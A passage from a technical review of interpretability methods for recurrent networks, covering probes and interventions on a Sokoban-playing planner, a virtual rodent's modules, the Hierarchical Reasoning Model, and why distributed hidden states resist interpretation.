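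The gap between 66.7 and 9.5 does not support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the answer depends on the specific hidden state the model computes. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the original and contains no information about the problem, yet the model still answered about 90% of the problems correctly. The gap shows that an input of zeros is very disruptive. Both replacements removed the original content, so the difference between their effects cannot measure how much that content mattered.

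The 9.5-point loss is a better but still rough guide to how much the content matters. Some of the loss may come from the input being unusual, which would exaggerate the content's importance. The loss could also be too low an estimate if the model normally uses the hidden state but, when it was missing, redid the work in the text that followed.

The selection of problems also exaggerates the losses, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall. Across all the problems tested, the model scored 72% with random vectors, close to the 72.6% listed for the final checkpoint of the same training run without intervention.

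Skipping the latent steps did more harm than filling them with random vectors, so having the extra steps may matter more than what they contain. But this comparison may rest on very few problems. The percentages correspond to 7 correct answers out of 21 with zeros, 19 with random vectors and 17 with the steps skipped, or to the same multiple of each number. If the subset had only 21 problems, the two-answer difference between random vectors and skipping could easily be luck, though the 12-answer difference between zeros and random vectors is unlikely to be.

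A better test would be to patch in the hidden state from a different problem, which would have a normal size and a typical direction but the wrong content. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the content would matter little. Errors that fitted the other problem would be strong evidence that the model uses what the state contains.

### A network that plays Sokoban

The most thorough interventions on a recurrent policy come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently, and a single wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

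In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays the game well. An ordinary LSTM stores its activations as a list, while a convolutional LSTM arranges them in a grid with the same layout as the board, with one number per channel in each square. The network updates each square from the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The version in the studies below stacks three such layers, each with 32 channels. It runs all three layers three times before every move, and each repetition is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer. The network learns from rewards alone, with no separate component that predicts the result of a move.

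The DRC solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, which suggested that it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) showed their network the opening position for six additional steps without letting it act, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

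The same network sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these detours with an equal number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more. The detours seem to have mainly given the network more time to compute. But more computation could help for many reasons, so the behaviour alone does not show that the network forms a plan.

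### Decoding a plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan, meaning a sequence of future moves, in a DRC that they trained themselves. For each square of the board, their linear probes predicted two things:

- the direction of the player's next move onto that square;
- the direction of the next push that moves a box off it.

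Each question had five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. A probe received only the 32 cell-state values of one layer at that square.

Most squares belong to the "never" class, so a probe that always gave that answer would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and gave all five classes equal weight. The scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the player's moves and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes, depending on the layer. Probes on the raw contents of the same square scored 0.23 and 0.25 respectively.

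That baseline is weak because one square of the board contains no information about nearby walls, whereas the cell state at that square receives information from its neighbours even in an untrained network. When the probes read a 3 × 3 block instead, the baseline rose to 0.46 and 0.52. The cell-state probes improved much less, to at most 0.90 and 0.95, so most of the information about a square's future was stored at that square. Their advantage over the baseline remained large.

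Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions showed the plan, usually as connected routes from boxes to targets. At the start of a level, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five steps (15 ticks), the decoded plan predicted the later moves better as the ticks passed.

They then built levels in which the obvious first push would block a corridor that the player needed to enter. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridors were shortest, but needed three extra steps when they were 14 squares long. One would expect this delay if a route has to spread back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

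The network did not always update its plan when the level changed. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found a way round in the examples shown, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route.

### Writing a different plan into the state

To test whether the network followed the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the cell state at squares along the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. They tested the player's route in 200 levels and a box's route in 200, and used random vectors of similar length as a control.

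| Layer changed | Player's route: probe / random (%) | Box's route: probe / random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 / 33.7 | 56.2 / 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 72.7 / 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 / 27.8 | 80.6 / 4.1 |

The probe's vectors worked much better than the random ones, but the random ones still worked fairly often, probably because each level had only two routes. Any disturbance that steered the network away from the short route could send it down the long one. The random vectors' results also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across five sets. The 56.2% success rate for the box's route is less impressive than it would have looked without this control.

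Another of their tests, which is harder to explain as damage, used 200 levels in which the network always made the careless first push and failed. In layer 2, adding the vector for "the player will step into the corridor" at the corridor's entrance often led the network to move the box aside and solve the level. Adding the vector for pushing the box aside did no better than random vectors in that layer, but in layer 3 it worked better than the corridor vector.

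Taufeeque and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024, on difficult standard levels. Instead of always adding the same vector, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / |p|²

Here p is the probe's weight vector. If the probe's output is 25 and α is 30, the formula changes the hidden state just enough to raise the output by 5. The researchers also set the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero, then checked whether the next action changed as intended.

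| What the probe predicts | Prediction, F1 (%) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of player's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The average counts all three alternative directions, including pushes that would leave a box stuck against a wall, which changing the hidden state often failed to produce. The best-case score counts a success if any of the three alternatives worked. Giving random vectors the same three attempts would show how much of the best-case score is due to chance.

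The probe for the next box predicted well but had almost no effect on the action. The network may still use this information, because the probe for the player's moves also had little effect here, although Bush and colleagues redirected the player in more than 90% of their simpler levels. A later study of the same network, which Taufeeque's group had trained, suggests that the weak effect was partly due to the probe.

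### Channels that stand for moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state h without using probes. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the activations marked future routes. A typical path channel represents a single direction. If the box-right channel is active at a square, the network will push a box right from that square. Of the 59 path channels, 20 represent box moves, 10 represent the player's moves and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 16 hold the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

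A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan. Directly changing the player's path channels altered the action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for interventions using the probe. For box moves the improvement was small, from 82.5% to 86.3%. The success rate for the player's channels is fairly low because they affect the action only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test did not separate those moments from the rest. An intervention can therefore fail even when the network uses the variable, because it changes the wrong direction in the hidden state or comes at the wrong time.

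The researchers also tested whether the path channels serve as memory. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation. This erased what the channel had carried over from earlier steps but still gave it a fairly normal value, which avoided much of the disruption that simply zeroing the channel can cause. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

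In the mean ablation test, replacing the LSTM's cell state c with its average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by about 21%, but doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any level. Most of what the network needed from one move to the next therefore seems to have passed through h, which is surprising because the cell is usually an LSTM's long-term store.

### How the network builds and drops a path

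Because each path channel has a readable meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could also interpret the weights that connect the channels. A convolutional kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how activity at one square affects the squares around it. The main steps are:

1. **Start.** Kernels that respond to the board image activate path channels beside the boxes, the targets and the player.
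2. **Extend.** Other kernels copy activity in the box-right channel one square to the right, which lengthens a path that began at a box. Matching kernels copy it one square to the left, which lengthens a path backwards from a target.
3. **Turn.** Weaker kernels copy activity from one direction's channel into another's. Since they are weaker, a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
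4. **Stop.** Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that cancel any activity spilling past them.
5. **Drop a dead end.** At a wall, the path channel becomes negative. The extension kernels carry this negative value back along the path and erase it square by square, until another branch can take over.
6. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at one square, each channel suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon silences its rival.
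7. **Act.** The channels for the player's moves copy the box's path, shifted to the squares where the player must stand. Further channels pick out the move at the player's present square and pass it to the output.

Extending the path from both ends saves time. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the player has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version of the network, the box-right channel starts active at squares 1 and 4. One application of the kernels fills in squares 2 and 3 and completes the path. Extending only from the box would take three applications.

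Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If both pushes competed there, the later one would disappear from the plan. The network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel, where it doesn't compete, and moves it into the short-term channel once the first box has passed.

In 2024, the group found no sign that the network compared several plans, but had low confidence in this conclusion. The later study shows competing paths in the hidden state at the same time and identifies the connections that select between them. When the researchers cut the connections between the box-down and box-right channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

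### Predictions from the mechanism

If negative values at walls cause the network to drop dead ends, making those values positive should make it keep bad paths. On one large level, this change produced a plan that ran through a wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on cases from 512 levels, the neighbouring part of the path survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that short-term channels also become negative when directions compete, so the test included cases unrelated to dead ends.

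A more striking prediction was that the network could be made to take the longer of two paths. It usually takes the shortest route because short paths connect first, not because the mechanism measures length. To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the starting hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity. When they left the longer path three squares short instead of two, the network took the shorter one. The test used only one level, but the explanation had predicted the unusual choice of the longer path.

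The mechanism also suggested a way to help the network solve levels much larger than the 10 × 10 boards used in training, where path activity faded before the two ends met. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, instead of 15. Larger multipliers could make the activity chaotic.

Four more networks, trained from different random weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. The explanation still does not cover how the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

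### Why the Sokoban network is easy to read

The DRC's design makes it likely that information about each part of the board is in a predictable place. Some channels are shifted by a square or two, but their patterns still match the layout of the walls and boxes. The design does not determine what the channels store, so the plan comes from training. A decoded route is also easy to compare with the level, because the game has only four moves and the whole board is visible.

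The robot hand's LSTM has no such layout. Shuffling its units along with their weights would leave its behaviour unchanged, so a unit's position doesn't indicate what it stores. The hand's movements are also continuous, and their outcome depends on friction and contact as well as on the network's output. For most robot controllers, researchers will have to search for directions in the hidden state with probes or comparisons between runs, as they have done when steering large robot models. The directions they find may predict the variable without affecting the action.

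A mobile robot's memory could be easier to read if its designers arranged the hidden state as a grid that matched the floor. Researchers could then write an obstacle into one cell, predict the detour and see whether the robot took it.

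## Testing whether the levels of a hierarchy do different jobs

The three layers of the Sokoban network share one design, and nobody assigned them different jobs. Designers of other networks call some modules "high-level" and others "low-level", usually meaning that one plans and the other carries out the plan. These labels describe the wiring or how often a module updates, but they do not show what the module learned in training. A module called high-level could hold only a smoothed copy of the joint angles.

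A label becomes testable once someone states what each level should do. Suppose the block-lifting robot has two levels, and its designer believes that the upper one counts lifts while the lower one moves the arm. The upper state should then change about once per lift, and the lower state should change throughout. After two lifts, the upper state should be nearly the same wherever the block is, whereas the lower state should depend on the block's position and hardly at all on the count. Patching the upper state should change the number of lifts but leave each lift normal, and damaging the lower state should spoil the movement but not the count. It makes sense to start with the predictions about when each state changes and what it depends on, because testing them requires only recordings and can show which interventions are worth trying.

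### Comparing timescales

A researcher can compare the levels' speeds by computing their power spectra, which show how much of each level's variation occurs at each frequency. But a slow level is not necessarily a high level. A unit that stored the height of the table would hardly change, yet it would have nothing to do with planning. Designers also often build the slowness in, as Yamashita and Tani did in their humanoid.

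Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had a slow and a fast recurrent core and learned using only the screen's pixels and the game score. The trained agents won more often than strong human players. The researchers also reported that the agents' learned representation encoded high-level knowledge of the game, an early sign that such knowledge can arise simply from training to win. A researcher would have to read and change the two cores separately to show that the slow core handled strategy and the fast core handled aiming, because decodable game knowledge does not by itself show this division.

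### Comparing what the levels encode

Two levels have different units, and often different numbers of them, so nobody can compare them unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares them by asking which situations each level treats as alike. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of situations and average each level's hidden state within each one.
2. Subtract the overall mean of each level.
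3. For each level, make a table of the similarity between every pair of situations, for example the dot product of their average states.
4. Compare the two tables.

As an example, take a simulated animal that runs and jumps in both a maze and a corridor. Its upper level has a single unit, which encodes the arena. Its lower level has two units, one for the movement and a weaker one for the arena:

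| Situation | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| running, maze | 1 | (2, 1) |
| jumping, maze | 1 | (−2, 1) |
| running, corridor | −1 | (2, −1) |
| jumping, corridor | −1 | (−2, −1) |

In the upper level, running in the maze resembles jumping in the maze (dot product 1) and differs from running in the corridor (−1). In the lower level, running in the maze resembles running in the corridor (3) and differs from jumping in the maze (−3).

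Centred kernel alignment (CKA) turns the comparison into one number. If K and L are the two similarity tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all pairs of situations. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a level's activity or multiplying all of it by a constant makes no difference. The local and distributed codes for the cup and gripper in the first section would therefore score 1 against each other.

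The CKA between the animal's two levels is 16/√(16 × 272), or about 0.24. The CKA between the lower level and a table built from the movement alone is 0.97. The lower level's second unit encodes the arena exactly, but CKA, like PCA, gives most weight to whatever varies most, which here is the movement. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out more generally that linear CKA depends on how strongly each representation varies along its different directions.

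The type of network also affects the similarity score. According to *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture. A low score between an LSTM level and a GRU level could therefore come from the difference in units rather than from a difference in the jobs the levels do.

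### A virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, applied all three kinds of test to a simulated rat. They based its body on measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head, and sensors for posture, motion and touch. A single network learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps;
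- collecting blue orbs in a maze;
- climbing out of a hilly bowl;
- tapping an orb with a forepaw and tapping it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

Nothing in the input named the task, so the network had to recognise it from the scene.

The network had two modules, a core and a policy module. The core, an LSTM layer, received features of the camera image and the body readings. Its output went to the policy module, which had one to three further LSTM layers and chose the movements. The policy module also received the sensory features directly. Each layer had 128 units.

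Core units typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and policy units over less than a second. Both modules used LSTM units and received the body readings, so the core could have followed every stride. Unlike in the humanoid, its slowness was not built into the units. The spectra were computed from ten-second windows, so they could not show slower fluctuations.

For the similarity analysis, Merel and colleagues sorted the recordings into 50 clusters of behaviour and averaged each layer's activity within each cluster. They then used CKA to compare the layers with each other and with several descriptions of the movement. The policy layers matched fast movements (5 to 25 cycles per second) best. The core matched movement less closely, and it matched slow movements better than fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the first tended to match slow features and the last fast ones.

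Even the last policy layer did not closely match the forces applied at the joints, and the researchers conclude that the network represents behaviours more than forces. This conclusion calls for caution because, as the two-level example shows, a layer can contain a variable exactly and still score low if something else varies more.

Activity in the core also separated clearly by task, while activity in the policy layers overlapped between tasks. When the rat used the same behaviours in two tasks, such as the maze and the tapping task, the last policy layer encoded them similarly in both, but the core did not. Networks with only one policy layer shared more of their representations between tasks, perhaps because a smaller network has to reuse more of what it learns.

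Some of this pattern could appear in any network whose activity follows its inputs. The rat's fast movements were very similar across tasks, and its slower movements were less similar. The four arenas also looked different, so a core with random weights might have separated the tasks by their scenery.

The training objective also produced part of the split. The core was trained only to help predict value, the reward the rat can still expect. The learning signal for the movements adjusted the policy module but never reached the core. Expected reward depends on the task and often changes over seconds, for example as the rat approaches an orb. A module trained to predict it should therefore be slow and specific to the task.

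Merel and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to check their methods, since they knew what each module had been trained for and their analyses recovered it. That is a good use of the result, but it doesn't show whether a network would divide the work this way without separate objectives. One way to find out would be to let the learning signal for movement reach the core.

### Silencing and stimulating the rodent's modules

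The interventions used the tapping task and two networks trained from different random starting weights. Both reliably reached the orb with distinctive movements, rearing and spinning jumps. Merel and colleagues picked the units whose activity changed most during these movements and held that activity at its average between the first and second taps.

Silencing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. Silencing units in the core usually had little effect on the movement, but the rat sometimes missed the orb despite jumping normally. The rat also completed fewer trials with policy units silenced than with core units silenced.

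They then tried to trigger a behaviour by overwriting a layer's cell states with the average sequence recorded during that behaviour. Doing this in the policy layers could make the rat spin in the middle of the tapping task, more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. Stimulating the core rarely produced spins and more often produced sudden dashes, like those the rat made when searching the maze.

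The size of these effects is weak evidence for different jobs, because silencing half of the last layer before the motor output would disturb movement in almost any network. The kind of error is better evidence, since a normal jump in the wrong direction suggests that the core influences where to go and the policy layers produce the movement. However, the evidence for such jumps is limited to examples from two networks, and the success of stimulation depended on the rat's posture and what it was already doing. A stronger test would count the normal jumps that missed and compare that number with the count after silencing the same number of randomly chosen core units.

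### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most closely studied recent hierarchy solves puzzles instead of controlling a body. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM, a network of 27 million parameters, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Its high-level module is meant for slow, abstract planning and its low-level module for fast, detailed computation. They trained it on very hard Sudokus, on finding the shortest path through 30 × 30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. It needed only about 1,000 training examples per task.

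Each module is a small transformer with its own hidden state, which holds 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle. The updates are

low ← f_L(low, high + input)

high ← f_H(high, low)

The low-level state updates twice for each update of the high-level state. Two such rounds make up a segment, and the network runs up to 16 segments on a puzzle. The analyses below treat each segment as one step. An output layer computes the answer from the high-level state alone.

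Wang and colleagues reported that a hierarchy emerged during training. Their evidence was the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states makes use of:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ are the variances along the principal components. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. The two-unit policy with variances of 18 and 2 would have a ratio of 400/328, or about 1.2. Across 100 Sudokus, the trained network's ratio was 89.95 for the high-level state and 30.22 for the low-level state. In an untrained copy the two were nearly equal, at 40.75 and 42.09. The researchers point out that higher areas of the mouse cortex also have higher participation ratios than lower areas.

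The untrained copy is a good control, and it shows that training created the difference. But the high-level state could use more directions without planning if it simply held the answer. Every puzzle has a different answer, so the stored answers would spread over more directions as the analysis included more puzzles. This would explain why the high-level ratio rose with the number of puzzles while the low-level ratio stayed flat. An untrained network would have no answers to store. Wang and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave open whether the network needs this hierarchy.

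### Doing without the levels

Several groups then removed the hierarchy to see whether performance dropped. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced the two four-layer modules with a single eight-layer module that updated at every step. It did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21. They note that this agrees with the ablations in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind those puzzles.

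Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, separated the effect of the levels from the effect of repetition. They trained networks of similar size on Sudoku and tested them on 500 new puzzles. A transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4% of them. A recurrent transformer with one hidden state and no levels solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. This lead means little, because 51.4% is the result for the best saved version, and a version from two training epochs later solved only 25.4%. The gap between one pass and repeated passes is far too large to be explained by such variation between saved versions.

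The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps two states but updates both with the same small network. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) lists TRM's accuracy on the hard Sudokus as 87.4% with 5 million parameters, compared with 55.0% for HRM. TRM was also trained differently, so the higher score does not show that sharing the weights helped.

These results make it very unlikely that separate modules explain HRM's success on Sudoku. They do not show what the two modules do in a network that has them, because the modules may divide the work even if one module could do it all.

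### Changing each level of HRM separately

To find out, Rodrigues and Kang intervened on the two states of the released Sudoku and maze networks. They set a state to zero or replaced it with the corresponding state from another puzzle. The table gives the change in percentage points, measured by the share of correct cells for Sudoku and by the share of valid paths for mazes:

| Intervention | Sudoku: high / low | Maze: high / low |
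|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | −19.3 / −19.3 | −32.5 / −8.5 |
| Zero at the last step only | −26.0 / under 1 lost | −38.5 / at most 4.5 lost |
| Another puzzle's state at step 4 | −60.6 / −2.3 | −0.8 / −43.2 |

In Sudoku, zeroing either state at every step lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 62.5%, close to the best one-pass transformer's 61.9%. Zeroing the low-level state at a single step had almost no effect, which suggests that the network can rebuild it from the high-level state and the clues. The high-level state was harder to replace. Freezing it after the first steps lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state made almost no difference.

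Patching gives the clearest evidence that the levels do different jobs. When the high-level state at step 4 was replaced with one from another Sudoku, the network did not recover, although it had 11 more steps and still received the original clues throughout. Its output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the given digits. Accuracy fell to about 18%, not far above the 11% of cells on which two unrelated solved grids agree by chance. The high-level state therefore holds most of the evolving solution to a Sudoku.

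The result was different for mazes, where replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onwards. Replacing the high-level state in the same way had little effect until the last step. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the intermediate path and that the high-level state matters most when the network produces its answer.

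This conclusion has to account for the small effect of zeroing the low-level state. The network may be able to rebuild a missing path but not easily discard a wrong one. Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand likewise seemed to do worse with outdated information than with none. Alternatively, the two states may simply have become inconsistent with each other. If the low-level state carries a path, parts of the other maze's route should appear in the output, which would be better evidence than a fall in valid paths.

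The interventions covered one trained network for each puzzle type, so the difference between Sudoku and mazes might come partly from the particular training runs. Even so, the Sudoku result is hard to reconcile with the original labels, because the "planning" module in the Sudoku network holds the answer itself, cell by cell.

### Gradual refinement or repeated guesses

Rodrigues and Kang describe the high-level state in Sudoku as a solution that the network gradually refines. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found a different pattern in individual puzzles and call it guessing. The error typically dropped a little at the start, stayed level for many steps and then suddenly fell to zero. In other cases the network settled at a false fixed point, a stable state with a wrong answer, and sometimes never left it.

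The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. If each puzzle has one sudden jump and the jumps happen at different steps, the average over 1,000 puzzles will improve smoothly. Freezing the high-level state early would stop progress on the puzzles that had not yet jumped, and freezing it later would affect fewer of them. The averages therefore can't show whether the state holds a partly finished solution or a complete but wrong guess.

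Ren and Liu treated the two levels as one state, so their analysis does not show which level holds the guesses. It does show that even a correct solution was not always stable. When the grid had only one row or one cell missing, the network kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this failure, so the architecture does not make it unavoidable.

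### Does the high-level state have a wider reach?

If the high-level module plans globally, we might expect a change to its state at one cell to affect distant parts of the puzzle. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested this in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* by adding noise to one cell's state and measuring where the hidden states changed. Their score is the share of the change that stayed in that cell's neighbourhood, which for a maze means within one cell along the path.

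On mazes, HRM's high-level state scored 0.373, whereas a change spread evenly would have scored 0.026. In both HRM and TRM, across three types of puzzle, changes to the high-level state were at least as local as changes to the low-level state. The researchers conclude that the high-level state makes local changes within a cycle and that repeated cycles then spread them further.

In mazes, TRM's high-level state scored 0.580 and its low-level state only 0.032, although the same weights update both. Two states can therefore behave very differently without separate modules, because the shared network receives different inputs when it updates each one.

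These scores describe how far a disturbance spreads through the hidden states, which may differ from its effect on the answer. Miyanishi and Morimura also got the opposite result with another measurement. When they ablated individual learned features in HRM, the low-level features had the more local effects in mazes. A claim that one level is "local" therefore needs to specify the intervention and the puzzle.

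### What probes found in HRM

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes to detect broken Sudoku rules. For each cell, a probe predicted whether the digit the network placed there also appeared elsewhere in the same row, column or box. At the last step, accuracy was 87.5 to 88.3% from the high-level state and 87.1 to 88.2% from the low-level state. Probe accuracy was therefore almost the same for the two states, even though they had responded very differently to patching.

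The accuracy is also hard to judge, because the study gives no score for always choosing the most common answer. A related probe, which predicted from the high-level state whether each cell was correct, scored 82.5%. HRM fills in about 82% of cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would score about the same unless the researchers balanced the two classes. The rule probes' accuracy rose from about 74% at the first step to 88% at the last, perhaps partly because fewer rules were broken by then.

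To test whether the network used these variables, the researchers removed the probes' directions from the hidden state. Performance changed very little, about as much as when they removed random directions. The same was true for mazes.

They then looked for important features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They converted each 512-number state into 2,048 features, set some to zero, converted the result back into a state and let HRM continue. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.42. In mazes the losses were 2.99 and 3.35 points. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles both removals raised accuracy by about 1.3 points.

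Rodrigues and Kang take this as evidence that HRM's computation is spread across the whole state and does not depend on a small set of features. The one exception was with 16 features, where removing the most active ones did more damage than removing random ones (3.08 points against 2.13). This difference was statistically clear, but it disappeared at 32, 50 and 64 features.

A simpler explanation for the match at 50 is that much of the loss may have come from converting the state into features and back, which is never exact. Of the 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the researchers drew the random features from the full set, only about six of each 50 would have been active more often than that, so removing them should have changed very little. Yet it did as much damage as removing the 50 most active features.

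The same explanation would fit a version of HRM trained with a fuller learning signal, where the losses were much larger but almost identical, at 29.64 and 29.63 points. It could also explain why removing 32 features caused a loss of about 12 points and removing 50 caused a loss of less than 4, if the quality of the conversion varied between the tests. The missing control is to convert the state into features and back without removing any. If that alone caused a loss of about 3 points, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether a few features matter.

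### Is removing one direction a fair test?

Removing a probe's direction takes out one of 512 dimensions. This is a fair test of whether the network depends on that direction, and the network seems not to. It is a much weaker test of whether the network uses information about broken rules, because other directions may carry the same information.

Rodrigues and Kang's measurements suggest that it was. When they retrained a rule probe with different random seeds, its accuracy hardly changed, but the cosine between the directions it found was only about 0.71. Removing one of these directions would leave another with √(1 − 0.71²), or about 70%, of its length. Some of that remainder may be noise, but a new probe might well have succeeded on the altered state. In mazes, some probes reached about 80% accuracy with directions that were almost unrelated across seeds.

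The researcher therefore needs to train a new probe after the removal. If the new probe works, the information is still there, and unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the network uses it. Iterative null-space projection removes each new probe's direction until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher would also have to repeat the removal at every update, because HRM could recompute the broken rules from the digits in the grid. The removal would have to cover both states, since probes could read the variable from either.

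Adding the information avoids some of these problems. Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban network by adding probe vectors to its state, and a similar experiment might work here. A researcher could add the vector for "breaks a rule" to the state of a correctly filled cell and see whether HRM changes the digit. If HRM changed it more often than after adding random vectors of the same length, that would be evidence that it uses the information. Repeating the experiment separately on the high-level and low-level states would show which matters for correcting mistakes.

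## Why distributed hidden states are hard to interpret

Rodrigues and Kang's probes could detect broken Sudoku rules in the hidden states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but removing the directions the probes had found changed almost nothing. A result like this may mean that the network doesn't use the variable that the probes detect, or that it stores the variable in a form the method can't isolate. Hidden states are hard to interpret for several reasons, and better probes address only some of them.

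### Units that mix variables

In the two-unit policy from the first section, each unit responded to both stored variables, and adding the units recovered one of them. If the variables are a and b, each equal to −1 or +1, dividing by √2 turns this mixture into a pure rotation:

u₁ = (a + b)/√2

u₂ = (a − b)/√2

If a rotation mixes two variables, a and b, across units u₁ and u₂, a researcher who varied only a would call u₁ an "a unit", and one who varied only b would call it a "b unit". Training has little reason to give each variable its own unit, because a rotation leaves all distances between states unchanged and the next layer can compute a = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 as easily as it can read a from a dedicated unit.

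A linear probe undoes the mixing if the researcher already knows to look for a. Without that knowledge, PCA doesn't help, because the variance is the same in every direction. Independent component analysis can still find the direction for a, because it searches for directions along which the values have a distinctive pattern. The state takes only two values along the direction for a, but three along u₁ (−√2, 0 and √2). If a and b instead followed bell curves of equal width, the recorded states would form a round cloud that looked the same in every direction. The researcher would then have to change the state along different directions and see which changes affected only one behaviour.

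### Weak signals with large effects

Ranking directions by variance can also hide the signal that controls the output. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied simple linear networks that receive a number and must output it after a delay. When they penalised large weights, the best network held the number steady along a single direction, which had the most variance and determined the output. When they penalised activity, the best networks kept the signal small for most of the delay, passing it through a chain of directions that amplified it just in time for the output.

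For example, suppose a signal passes through a chain of three directions, with a value of 0.01 in the first, 0.1 in the second a step later, and 1 in the output direction a step after that. The output direction accounts for 99% of the squared activity, but adding 0.01 to the first direction at the start doubles the final output. Adding the same amount to the output direction at the start has no effect, because that value is gone by the time the network produces its final output. A PCA plot would show the output direction but might omit the first as noise.

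The remedy is to calculate how much a small change along each direction, at each moment, would alter the later output. Qian and Pehlevan did this and found that the most active directions increasingly differed from the most influential ones as the penalty on activity grew. The chains also amplified noise, so the heavily penalised networks were the most sensitive to it. A network trained with noise in its units, like Han and colleagues' two-level controller, is therefore unlikely to learn the extreme version of this code.

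### More features than units

A network can also store more variables than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Two units can hold three on-off features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

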